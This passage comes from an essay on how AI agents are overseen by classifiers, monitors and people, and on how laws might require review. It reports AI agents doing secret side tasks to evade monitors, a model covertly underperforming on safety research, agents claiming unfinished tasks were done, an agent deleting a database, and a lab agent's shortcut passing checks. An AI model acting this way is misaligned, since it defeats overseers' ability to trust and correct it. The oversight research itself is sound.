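where TV measures how different leaks and normal answers look, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). Accuracy here is the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of normal answers allowed, so guessing scores 50%.

In the easiest cases, the mistake was obvious, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked whether the value was the right kind scored 100%, while nine language models averaged 60.9%. The more capable models did not clearly do better, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Telling the models what to check raised their average from about 59% to 84%.

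When a single conversation couldn't settle a case, Xu reran the request with the other customer's data changed. If the answer changed too, it depended on data the assistant should not have used. Models scored 90% when given both runs and a rule for comparing them, but performed at chance when asked to imagine the second run. The method is harder to use when an assistant words its answers differently each time, because many harmless differences then look like leaks.

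Xu also had two leading models review the test, and both approved all 40 of its topics. A simple statistical check then revealed a bias that both had missed, and correcting it invalidated three of Xu's findings. The practical lesson for companies is to use ordinary code for any rule they can state exactly. For example, a program that counts the live records a command would delete is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model. But few programs can judge whether a vague request authorized the deletion, which is the judgment Anthropic's classifier most often got wrong.

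### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

An overseer may also be less capable than the system it checks. In March, Anthropic's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the company also sold the more powerful Opus 4.6. Using a cheaper model makes sense when it must check so many actions, but a developer testing its strongest model has no stronger model to use as the overseer.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this problem through four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

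1 ÷ [1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) ÷ 400)]

A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. But general ability doesn't translate equally into skill at every game, so Engels and colleagues fitted a separate relationship between the two for each game. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general rating was 400 points higher than the overseer's.

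| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Join other players in finding a secret enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

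These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a still stronger one. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps works 80% of the time, all three work only 51% of the time. Risk also compounds over repeated rounds of oversight. If each round had a 1% chance of a permanent failure, the chance of avoiding one would fall to half after 69 rounds.

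The percentages are not forecasts for real systems, because the games were simple, the models are now well behind the frontier, and the opponents misbehaved only because they were instructed to. The differences between games may be more useful. In three of them, general ability helped the overseer more than the opponent. Backdoor Code was the exception, but mainly because stronger models were better at writing programs that still worked, not at hiding the flaw in a working program. The choice of task can therefore favor the overseer.

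METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) supports the general pattern. In its tests, agents did a software task while secretly working on a second one, and other models read the records and tried to catch them. Detection rates rose with the monitor's capability and fell with the agent's. When the monitors couldn't read the agent's reasoning, the agent's chance of success rose with the ratio of its time horizon to the monitor's. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can handle. METR used only six main tasks and nine secret ones. The agents had no special training in concealment, so agents with such training might do better.

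Reading the agent's written reasoning can make up for some of the difference. Monitors caught OpenAI's GPT-5 in 52% of its successful secret tasks without seeing its reasoning and 80% when they could see it. This helps explain why OpenAI wants its first capability threshold to depend on monitorability. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed its model Astra covertly underperforming on safety research, as thezvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

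One response is to use a stronger overseer. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and identifying what the user wanted. They also warned that their reviewer can't guarantee security and isn't designed to catch a model that strategically hides its intentions. Using the same kind of model as the overseer closes the gap in ability but makes shared mistakes more likely. A rival company's best model might share fewer of those mistakes, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest the difference would be modest.

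Overseers can also get more information. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways earlier tests hadn't captured, then added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. Debate is another source of information because each side has a reason to expose the other's errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticize.

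*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) seeks formal guarantees by combining methods that make an agent act cautiously with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to set a limit on future errors. Such guarantees usually require new cases to resemble past ones, which is hard to ensure when each new model can do things the last one couldn't.

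## What must people still do when the overseer is software?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that "natural persons" (human beings) can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. A company whose agents take a million actions a day will want software to do as much of this oversight as possible. The Act doesn't specify how much software may do, and official guidance doesn't settle the question yet. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk and leave the duties to later guidelines. The Commission adds that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court is unlikely to do so soon, because the oversight duty doesn't apply to most high-risk systems until December 2027.

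### What Article 14 lets software do

On a permissive reading, Article 14 concerns what a person can do, and software may do the rest. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads it as requiring that someone be able to override the system, whether or not anyone is present. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a user's post on a Commission-hosted forum, describes hypothetical software agents that record each decision and each opportunity to intervene, then check whether the legal conditions for oversight were met at that moment.

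The wording gives this reading some support. Article 14(3) lets a developer build oversight measures into the system, and a classifier that blocks or escalates actions could be one. The overseer needs the abilities listed in Article 14(4) only "as appropriate and proportionate". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes from this phrase that a person doesn't always have to approve an action before it happens. Apart from the special rule on biometric matches, whether prior approval is needed depends on the findings of the risk assessment.

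Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, is stricter. Its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) recommends that a person validate each action in most high-risk uses, even when there are many actions, and discourages review after the fact because harm to someone's rights may be hard to reverse. In its example of an AI-controlled insulin pump, a doctor must validate or adjust every dose. The guideline isn't binding, and AESIA concedes that high volumes often make it impossible to validate each action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* takes a position in between. It considers later review insufficient when an action can't be undone and the remaining risk to health, safety or rights is unacceptable.

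Automated monitoring can also supply evidence. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a structured record can help show that oversight took place, but only if someone can interpret it, and that even then it doesn't discharge the duty. For example, a log might show that an agent deleted a storage volume at 3:12 and that a classifier allowed it. If the log doesn't show whose data was on the volume or what the user had authorized, nobody can use it to judge the deletion.

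These readings differ mostly over how often a person must act. Under all of them, people still need the abilities listed in Article 14(4), such as understanding the system's limits and being able to override it. Once a company adds an automated overseer, people must also understand the overseer's limits. If the company's classifier misses most actions that exceed a vague request, as Anthropic's did in one independent test, and nobody at the company knows this, then nobody there properly understands the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that people can meet Article 14(4) at all, because the provision assumes that they can follow an agent's behavior in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions.

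### The work that stays with people

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe the head of a research group who has an AI agent handle her correspondence. It answers routine messages, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, dozens of times an hour. Approving each action would take up the time she hoped to save. Instead, she decides in advance what the agent may do, which considerations matter and which messages it must pass to her. Afterward she reads what it did and revises her instructions. Baum and colleagues think this kind of oversight is compatible with Article 14, but only when it complements intervention in the cases the agent escalates.

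People must set the limits because these depend on how much harm and inconvenience is tolerable. In the earlier example, the overseer checks a million actions, misses ten of the 100 harmful ones, and raises about 5,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold might miss only five but raise about 20,000 false alarms, which is 3,000 more for each additional harmful action caught. If a person paid $90 an hour spends two minutes on each false alarm, catching one more harmful action costs $9,000. That is worth paying to save a customer's database, but not to prevent a misspelled name.

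The limits must also hold when the agent does not follow its instructions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that a model told not to delete files may still delete them. An agent that summarizes email should be able to read messages but not send or delete them.

Software deals with the easy cases, so those escalated to people are fewer but harder. The reviewer needs to know what the agent is trying to do, what it has done so far and what will happen if the action waits. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests that the agent continue with any work that doesn't depend on the held action, which would reduce the pressure to approve quickly. An agent closing a company's monthly accounts could hold one suspicious payment and keep matching receipts.

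Focusing on difficult cases may also make the work more bearable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. The experts often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes and making sure borderline answers were graded fairly. The study was small and examined how people experienced the work, so it doesn't show that they caught more errors this way.

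Someone also has to audit what the overseer allowed, because actions it wrongly allows never reach the person who decides escalated cases. Some harm appears only across many actions. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, the agent declines so many meetings that a student ends up without supervision. Each refusal might look reasonable, so an overseer that judged them one at a time could allow them all.

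People must be able to switch off both the agent and its overseer. If they switch off the overseer first, the agent keeps acting without oversight, so it is safer to design the agent to stop whenever its overseer stops. But an overseer can also do damage by wrongly blocking an emergency repair, so someone needs the authority to suspend it and make its decisions in the meantime.

### An automated check in a fruit fly laboratory

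*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory where scientists test AI agents on ordinary research tasks. The team writes repeatable tasks with criteria for success, runs agents such as Claude Code and Codex on them, then examines the results and logs. Nobody watches the agents continuously. Passi and Singh observed the team's discussions and talked to its members about what went wrong.

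In one task, the agent had data on the movements of fruit flies as a small light went on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and off, then average the results across all the flies. Instead, it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's final numbers fell within the permitted margin and it passed. The team found the error when it reviewed the agent's steps, and the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". An automated overseer that checked only the result would have missed the error, and the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with different flies.

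Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of its actions, control over its behavior, and timely intervention. Intervention depends on the other three. But a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done, and Passi and Singh found that developers tend to concentrate on intervention.

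They also distinguish three practices, the first of which is auditing after the fact. The team discovered the fly problem this way, but it can take a lot of reading. In a separate study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read.

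The second practice is monitoring during the work. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher could first check a simple graph to see whether the left and right legs alternated, as they should in a walking fly. But the graph would still look plausible if every label were attached to the wrong video frame. This can happen when an agent carelessly moves data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

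Steering, the third practice, means setting the agent's task and limits before it starts. The team debated how much of the scientific method to put in the instructions. Sparse instructions left the agent to guess, while detailed ones could give away the solution the agent was being tested on. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones.

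The study doesn't measure how often such failures happen, and a laboratory that tests agents probably examines their work more closely than most companies would. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations decide in advance who may halt an agent, cancel its logins or demand a rerun, and that they give those people enough time to do this work.

### Planted errors and random audits

Planted errors can test both automated overseers and human reviewers, provided the errors can't take effect if the overseer allows them. AESIA recommends a similar "forced error" mode for testing human reviewers, but only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries". When a reviewer misses one, the company could give them a break, a different task or retraining. Testers can also give an agent an impossible task, such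 as summarizing a deleted file, to see whether it reports that it can't do it.

Small tests can be misleading. If an overseer catches all 50 planted actions, its true miss rate could still plausibly be almost 6%. To look for kinds of error that the testers didn't think of, auditors can examine a random sample of the actions that the overseer allowed. If a share p of those actions is harmful, the chance that a sample of n actions contains at least one harmful action is

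1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 in 1,000 allowed actions is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one harmful action, and a sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance. If auditors recognize only a share d of the harmful actions they review, p × d replaces p in the formula. The table shows roughly how many actions they must audit for a 95% chance of recognizing at least one harmful action.

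| Harmful share of allowed actions | Auditor recognizes all of them | Auditor recognizes 60% | Auditor recognizes 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 500 | 2,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 21,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 2.1 million |

The lower recognition rates are close to those of participants in Yan's permission study (60%) and Anthropic's paid testers (14%). An auditor as inattentive as the testers would need about seven times as many audits as a perfect one, so a few careful experts may be more useful than a large team.

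The last row is for an overseer that misses ten harmful actions among a million. At two minutes each, 300,000 audits would take 10,000 hours. Random audits are therefore a poor way to find very rare failures, though they can show that failures are not common. If 3,000 perfect audits find nothing, the harmful share is probably below 1 in 1,000. With a million actions a day, hundreds could still be harmful.

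Auditors can do much better by focusing on the most dangerous actions. Suppose 8,000 of the million daily actions are irreversible, and five of the ten misses are among them. The harmful share is then 1 in 1,600, and about 4,800 audits, or 160 hours of work, give a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. Auditors should also read some runs from beginning to end, because they could approve every refusal in the student's case if they saw each one separately.

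### Who checks the checker

A second model that checks the overseer would itself need checking. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, explains that oversight also gives attackers a new target. In the paper's model, human overseers rely on software to interpret the AI system's behavior, so an attacker who tampered with that software could make a dangerous system look safe. A capable AI agent might also try to evade oversight.

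One proposal is to buy the system and its overseer from different developers. This makes it less likely that one company's mistake or hidden interest affects both, although models from rival companies still tend to miss some of the same things. Another proposal is to involve outsiders. Ditz and colleagues include an external advisory board in their model and discuss red teaming, in which testers simulate attacks. Passi and Singh want organizations, before they adopt an agent, to demand access to logs and a right to independent assessment, so that they don't depend on the vendor's goodwill after an incident.

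A third answer is to keep records that neither the system nor the overseer can alter. Each log entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing one entry breaks the chain of codes after it. If an outside party holds copies of the codes, nobody can secretly rewrite the log. But the codes don't show whether an entry was true when it was written. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a study in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when the state of the computer showed otherwise, so a bank's record of a payment is better evidence than the agent's account of it.

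Even with these measures, every checker in theory still needs a checker, but in practice the work can shrink at each level. A software overseer might check a million actions a day, a test team might plant a few hundred errors a month, and an outside auditor might examine the test team's methods once a year, which is little enough work for people to do carefully.

Baum and colleagues also want responsibility to end with a person. Whoever sets an agent's instructions must answer for harm that their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong, because they had the chance to take precautions. Answering means explaining and justifying what they did, and they are to blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse it. Without this distinction between answering for harm and being blamed for it, an overseer could easily become what the legal scholar Melanie Fink, cited in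 *AI Agents Under EU Law*, calls a "liability sponge" for failures beyond their control.

### Losing the skill to oversee

All this work requires people who can tell when software has done a job badly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation erodes that ability. An operator who no longer runs an industrial plant by hand loses practice, but must take over when the automatic controls fail, which is when the job is hardest. Bainbridge also noted that even motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. The first operators of an automated plant may manage well because they once ran it manually, but their successors will lack that experience.

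Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve plans that read smoothly, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and training then produces agents whose plans are easier to approve without thinking.

The evidence of skill loss is still limited. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterward. Differences between the patients could explain some of the decline. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence about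 supervising agents.

Their remedies include regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the agent's. They would also prevent people from giving approvals they benefit from, and remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They acknowledge that tracking how reviewers behave is a form of workplace surveillance, and that any metric can lose its value once it becomes a target. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, also recommends structured practice without AI and compares it to pilots flying without autopilot.

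Mitchell and colleagues propose these remedies without testing them, but older research supports two of them. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills had mostly survived a lack of practice, but many struggled with mental tasks such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. Practice without AI should therefore exercise judgment as well as routine skills. A 2007 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues supports the use of planted errors. People who searched for rare targets did better after short sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback. Neither study involved AI agents.

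### Governing goals instead of steps

Another view is that people should govern goals and outcomes and leave the steps to software. Managers have long worked this way. Baum and colleagues cite the management writer Peter Drucker, who advised managers to set goals and limits, let subordinates do the work and then assess the results. This avoids approval fatigue, and it is probably the best approach where results appear quickly and are easy to measure and reverse. For software that retimes traffic signals, engineers could set a maximum wait for pedestrians and compare journey times every week.

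It works less well when the method matters, as the fly experiment showed, or when a bad outcome can't be undone. Managers also rely on what employees know without being told. An AI agent has no professional training or experience of the organization to fill gaps in its instructions, so Baum and colleagues want people to write down the reasons behind their rules. But as Passi and Singh observe, spelling out every important detail can take so much effort that delegating isn't worthwhile.

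Governing by goals can also become nominal if a company writes a detailed policy and inspects the logs every month but changes nothing. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and they suspect that current agents don't meet their conditions for this kind of oversight. Under these conditions, an agent must be able to take up the reasons behind its instructions, leave records that people can compare with those instructions, and change its behavior when the instructions change. They think companies should delay deploying an agent for a high-risk use until it meets these conditions. They leave open whether deploying it sooner would violate Article 14, since the answer depends on each system's risks, autonomy and context.

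## How should a legal requirement for review be written?

Legislators might doubt that any wording can help, since reviewers often miss errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the fullest case for that doubt. Green examined 41 documents on how officials should oversee algorithms, most of them laws and bills. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches require something people mostly can't do, because people tend to follow bad advice from software and override good advice.

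He also argues that a safeguard that doesn't work is worse than none, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts rearrest, when sentencing offenders. It relied on the judges' discretion to correct the score's errors, and upheld the sentence in the case because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green points out that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which raises the concerns that had troubled the court. Oversight also shifts blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the software companies blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

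Green would supervise the algorithms by making the agency justify the system in writing before using it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is reliable, suits the decision and violates no fundamental right. If the plan relies on human reviewers, experiments would have to show that they can do the job, first with ordinary people and then with the staff who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

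There are good replies to parts of Green's argument. He defines oversight as judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, so his evidence has little bearing on setting limits in advance, auditing or halting a system. Much of it concerns judges and others who can replace a prediction with a worse one, not reviewers who can only delay an action. People can also do better than he implies in his summary when they see plain descriptions, as in Yan's study, and Green accepts that better design could help. Public approval also works better for a city buying one scoring tool than for a company that changes the model behind its agents every few months.

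His burden of proof is easier to adapt. A law could let a company count human review as a safeguard only after it has shown that its reviewers catch errors.

### What triggers review

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by risk class, which depends mainly on what a system is for, so companies can usually tell in advance whether a hiring tool is covered. But the class is a poor guide to the risk of individual actions. An agent that maintains a car rental database is probably not in a high-risk class, even though it can delete every reservation.

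The Illinois General Assembly's *Meaningful Human Review of Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) bases its requirement on function instead. The bill, HB 3567, which Representative Amy Briel introduced in February 2025, would bar state agencies from using automated decision-making systems without "continuous meaningful human review" when they deliver public benefits or materially affect someone's rights, liberties, safety or welfare. Reviewers would need training, an understanding of the system's risks and limits, and authority to approve, deny or modify its decisions.

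The bill doesn't define "continuous", and the number of staff an agency needs depends on the definition. Suppose an agency handles 20,000 benefit claims a week. If a person must spend six minutes on each claim, the agency needs 2,000 hours of review a week, or about 63 full-time employees who spend 80% of their time reviewing. If someone only has to watch a dashboard, the agency might need two or three employees.

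Singapore's non-binding guidance for AI agents focuses on which actions need human approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in January 2026, recommends approval at "significant checkpoints", such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, because people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. In a May revision, IMDA lists permanent deletions, payments and outgoing messages as examples of irreversible actions. It also recommends checkpoints for unusual behavior, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

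A law that required review of every irreversible action would cover too much. An agent that answers customers' email takes an irreversible action with every reply, and a person who had to approve every reply would soon approve them without reading. The law could add a measure of scale, such as the number of people affected or the amount of money involved. It should then count related actions together, or an agent could avoid review by splitting one deletion of 50,000 records into 50,000 deletions.

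The law should also specify how much one approval covers. IMDA includes a case study of Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, whose users approve file edits for one session but can approve a shell command (a text instruction to the computer) permanently for a project or command. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command looks suspicious. Without that check, an approval given months earlier might count as consent to a deletion today under a statute that required only "approval".

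### How long, and what happens on silence

A fixed minimum time would be harder to enforce than it looks. If the law required two minutes per approval, a reviewer could open a file, look away and click when the time was up. Two minutes is also more than a reviewer needs to approve the correction of a misspelled name, and not enough to review a plan to move a database. Colorado's Rule 6.2 instead refers to the time "reasonably necessary", which suits more cases but leaves companies unsure how much is enough.

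A limit on workload would be easier to check. If a company's own tests show that its reviewers need five minutes per case to catch most errors, and they spend 80% of their time reviewing, each can handle nine cases an hour. A regulator could compare that number with the company's logs. IMDA suggests tracking response times as a possible sign of fatigue or automation bias. That is a better use of response times than requiring a minimum review time, because an expert may rightly reject an obvious mistake in five seconds.

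Fixed periods make more sense when an institution has to examine a whole system. HB 3567 would require an agency to send an impact assessment to the governor and legislative leaders at least 30 days before it starts using a system. But the bill would give them no new power to block the system, so a recipient with concerns could do little in that time except object.

IMDA recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when an agent tries something new that no approval policy covers. This default could also block an urgent repair, so a statute should either name the protective actions that can proceed without a supervisor's response or provide a separate emergency rule.

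### Limiting an emergency exception

An emergency exception should be narrower than the one in California's SB 833, which an agency's own staff could invoke whenever they found approval too disruptive. The Pentagon's exemption for defensive weapons is a better model because it names the threats it covers.

A civilian exception could follow the same approach. It could apply to a particular event rather than a type of software, and cover only protective actions the company has tested and listed in advance. It should also end unless a person renews it. A list will leave something out, and an agent might then have to wait while damage spreads. But a general permission to do whatever seems urgent would rely on the agent's judgment, which can be poor. The agent at PocketOS, for example, deleted a database to solve a credentials problem.

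### Proving that the review was real

Colorado's Rule 6.2 makes the employer prove that a manager did more than follow the score. The *AMPLIFY Act*, a proposed Colorado ballot initiative (#40 for 2025–2026) that its sponsors filed as a drafting outline, would bar a company from describing its process as meaningfully human-reviewed if the reviewer lacks authority or relevant information, or "merely rubber-stamps" the output. This would help against false advertising, but the outline doesn't explain how to detect a rubber stamp.

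HB 3567 would require at least one of the people responsible for human review to sign the impact assessment. The assessment would cover accuracy, bias, security and foreseeable misuse, but the bill doesn't require a test of whether the reviewers catch errors. It could therefore reproduce the problem Green describes, with reviewers signing off on a system they didn't choose and may be unable to oversee.

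IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and looking for any whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'. These figures can show where to investigate, but a low rejection rate may simply mean that the agent works well.

Utah has published more useful figures. In January 2026 it began a trial in which Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases over five months, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The software referred the other 28% to a physician because of complications or missing tests, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. They therefore disagreed with about 15% of all its decisions, including both renewals and referrals. That is some evidence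 that they were exercising judgment, but it doesn't show how many errors they missed. Adding deliberate errors to the cases they review would measure that directly.

### When duties relax

If review works and finds few problems, permanently requiring humans to approve everything wastes effort. Utah has tried to reduce this duty in stages. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to write first-time acne prescriptions there. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that a 2024 law lets the state agree not to enforce certain rules against companies in trials like this one.

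HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% once a month. The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already* adds that, under the agreement, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, which lasts four weeks and covers at least 100 patients.

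The error rate and the number of prescriptions limit what can be learned at each stage. Suppose one prescription in 200 contains a serious error, each patient gets one prescription, and Nolla later writes 1,000 a month.

| Stage | Prescriptions checked | Chance that they include at least one serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | 100 | 39% |
| Weekly review afterward | 400 | 87% |
| Monthly sample of 10% | 100 a month | 39% each month |

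So the first stage would more likely than not pass without a serious error, even if the system later made one for five patients in every thousand. That may be acceptable for acne, because the trial covers only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The company's medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Reviewing the same number of patients as in this trial would be far too few for a drug that could kill one patient in 200.

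A law should therefore make each stage depend on results as well as on a number of patients. Nolla must report harmful events within 24 hours, and it must also report how often its AI agrees with the physicians, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Regulators could use those reports to decide whether to relax review. HealthDay reports that two other companies in Utah's program need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

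Duties should also return when the system changes. Discussing the Doctronic trial, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, warned that a company may be able to change its software significantly after the state has accepted it, with less scrutiny than at the start. HB 3567 addresses this by requiring a new impact assessment before any material change and at least every two years. Replacing an AI agent's model should usually count as a material change, because reviewers learned to trust the old model.

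### How large a promise will courts enforce?

Companies might also prove their oversight by contract. A company could promise clients a large payment if its work fails. A rival that only pretended to check couldn't afford to make the same promise. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Andreas Bauer models how large a promised payment courts would enforce. The "penalty" in his model is a sum the two parties agree on, not a regulator's fine.

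Suppose a job is worth v and the client can prove a failure with probability θ. The promised payment fully compensates the client on average only if it is at least v ÷ θ. Proof is harder if the people who check the work use the same AI model that produced it, because they may share its errors. Bauer writes this as

θ = θ₀(1 − s)

where θ₀ is the chance of proving a failure without shared errors and s is the reduction that they cause. If θ₀ is 0.85 and s is 0.4, θ is 0.51, so the company must promise about twice the value of the job. It must also have the money or insurance to pay.

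English courts refuse to enforce an agreed sum if it is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. Bauer assumes that courts could accept human oversight as such an interest, but only where the promise is large enough to make real oversight worth paying for. That creates a circle, since companies maintain oversight only if courts enforce large promises, and courts enforce large promises only if they protect real oversight. In symbols,

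m′ = 1 + λF(m)

where m is the multiple of the loss that companies currently expect courts to enforce, and m′ is the multiple that follows from that expectation. F(m) is the share of cases in which m is large enough to support real oversight, and λ is the most that courts would add to ordinary compensation.

For England, Bauer sets λ at 3. If companies expect a multiple of 2.5, that is enough in about 77% of cases, so the expected multiple rises toward 3.3 and eventually to 4. If they expect 1.5, it is enough in only about 1% of cases, and the multiple falls to 1, where no promise can prove that oversight is real. The tipping point between these outcomes is an expected multiple of 1.77. Where λ is below about 1.95, as Bauer believes it is in the US and Austria, the multiple always falls to 1. A long enough loss of insurance could push England below the tipping point, and restoring the insurance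 would not reverse the fall.

A computer has checked the core logic, so the main doubts concern the assumptions. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted human oversight as a legitimate interest. The English ceiling of 4 comes from a single dispute over a default interest rate, and other plausible inputs put the tipping point between 1.62 and 2.20. The model also assumes that every contract sets the highest multiple courts might allow. Bauer shows that the tipping point would disappear if contracts set only the multiple that companies expected. Companies could also avoid much of the problem by drafting the payment as an ordinary obligation instead of a penalty for breach. Bauer runs a compliance firm, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

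Legislators therefore shouldn't base a statute on the precise numbers. But the model gives a plausible reason not to rely on private contracts alone. If nobody expects courts to enforce large promises, people may never make any.

### Who is negligent when oversight fails?

Negligence law applies after someone has suffered harm, and the blame can easily fall on the person nearest to the machine. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been watching a television show, while Uber settled with the victim's family. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that a law that assigns people a task they can't reliably perform sets them up to breach it.

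The proposal starts from a formula associated with the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a company could show its reviewers plain descriptions instead of raw commands for $20,000 a year, and this would cut the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 6% to 2%. The precaution saves an average of $40,000, so the company is negligent if it doesn't take it. But if an AI system detects tumors in patterns that no doctor can see, no amount of effort lets the doctor verify the result, and the formula gives no useful standard for the doctor.

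Htin would therefore put the duties on companies. The organization that uses the system would have to design the reviewer's role around what people can do, for example by having a judge record reasons before seeing a risk score. It would also have to train reviewers on how the system fails. The developer would have to show that its system is robust. If the system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognized risk management standard. Both companies would have to monitor the system in use and report failures.

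This would place responsibility on the companies that can change the design. The defense is the weak point, because a developer could follow every step of a risk management standard, keep excellent records and still sell a system that reviewers can't oversee. Courts should give more weight to tests of how many errors reviewers catch. Negligence law also can't replace a duty to act beforehand, because it can't fully compensate a victim whose loss exceeds what the company can pay.

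### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration, not the text of any law. The numbers are placeholders.

1. A company must not let an AI agent take an irreversible action that affects more than 100 people or $50,000, alone or together with related actions, until a qualified person approves it.
2. The request must state in plain words what the action will change. The reviewer must have enough time and information to judge it, and authority to refuse. If nobody answers, the action must not proceed.
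3. During an attack or other imminent danger, the agent may take a protective action without approval if the company has tested and listed that action in advance. A person must review it within one hour.
4. The company must regularly test its reviewers with planted errors. In any dispute, it must prove that its review met this clause.
5. The regulator may replace prior approval with sampling for a type of action if the test results justify it. Prior approval resumes when the company materially changes the agent.

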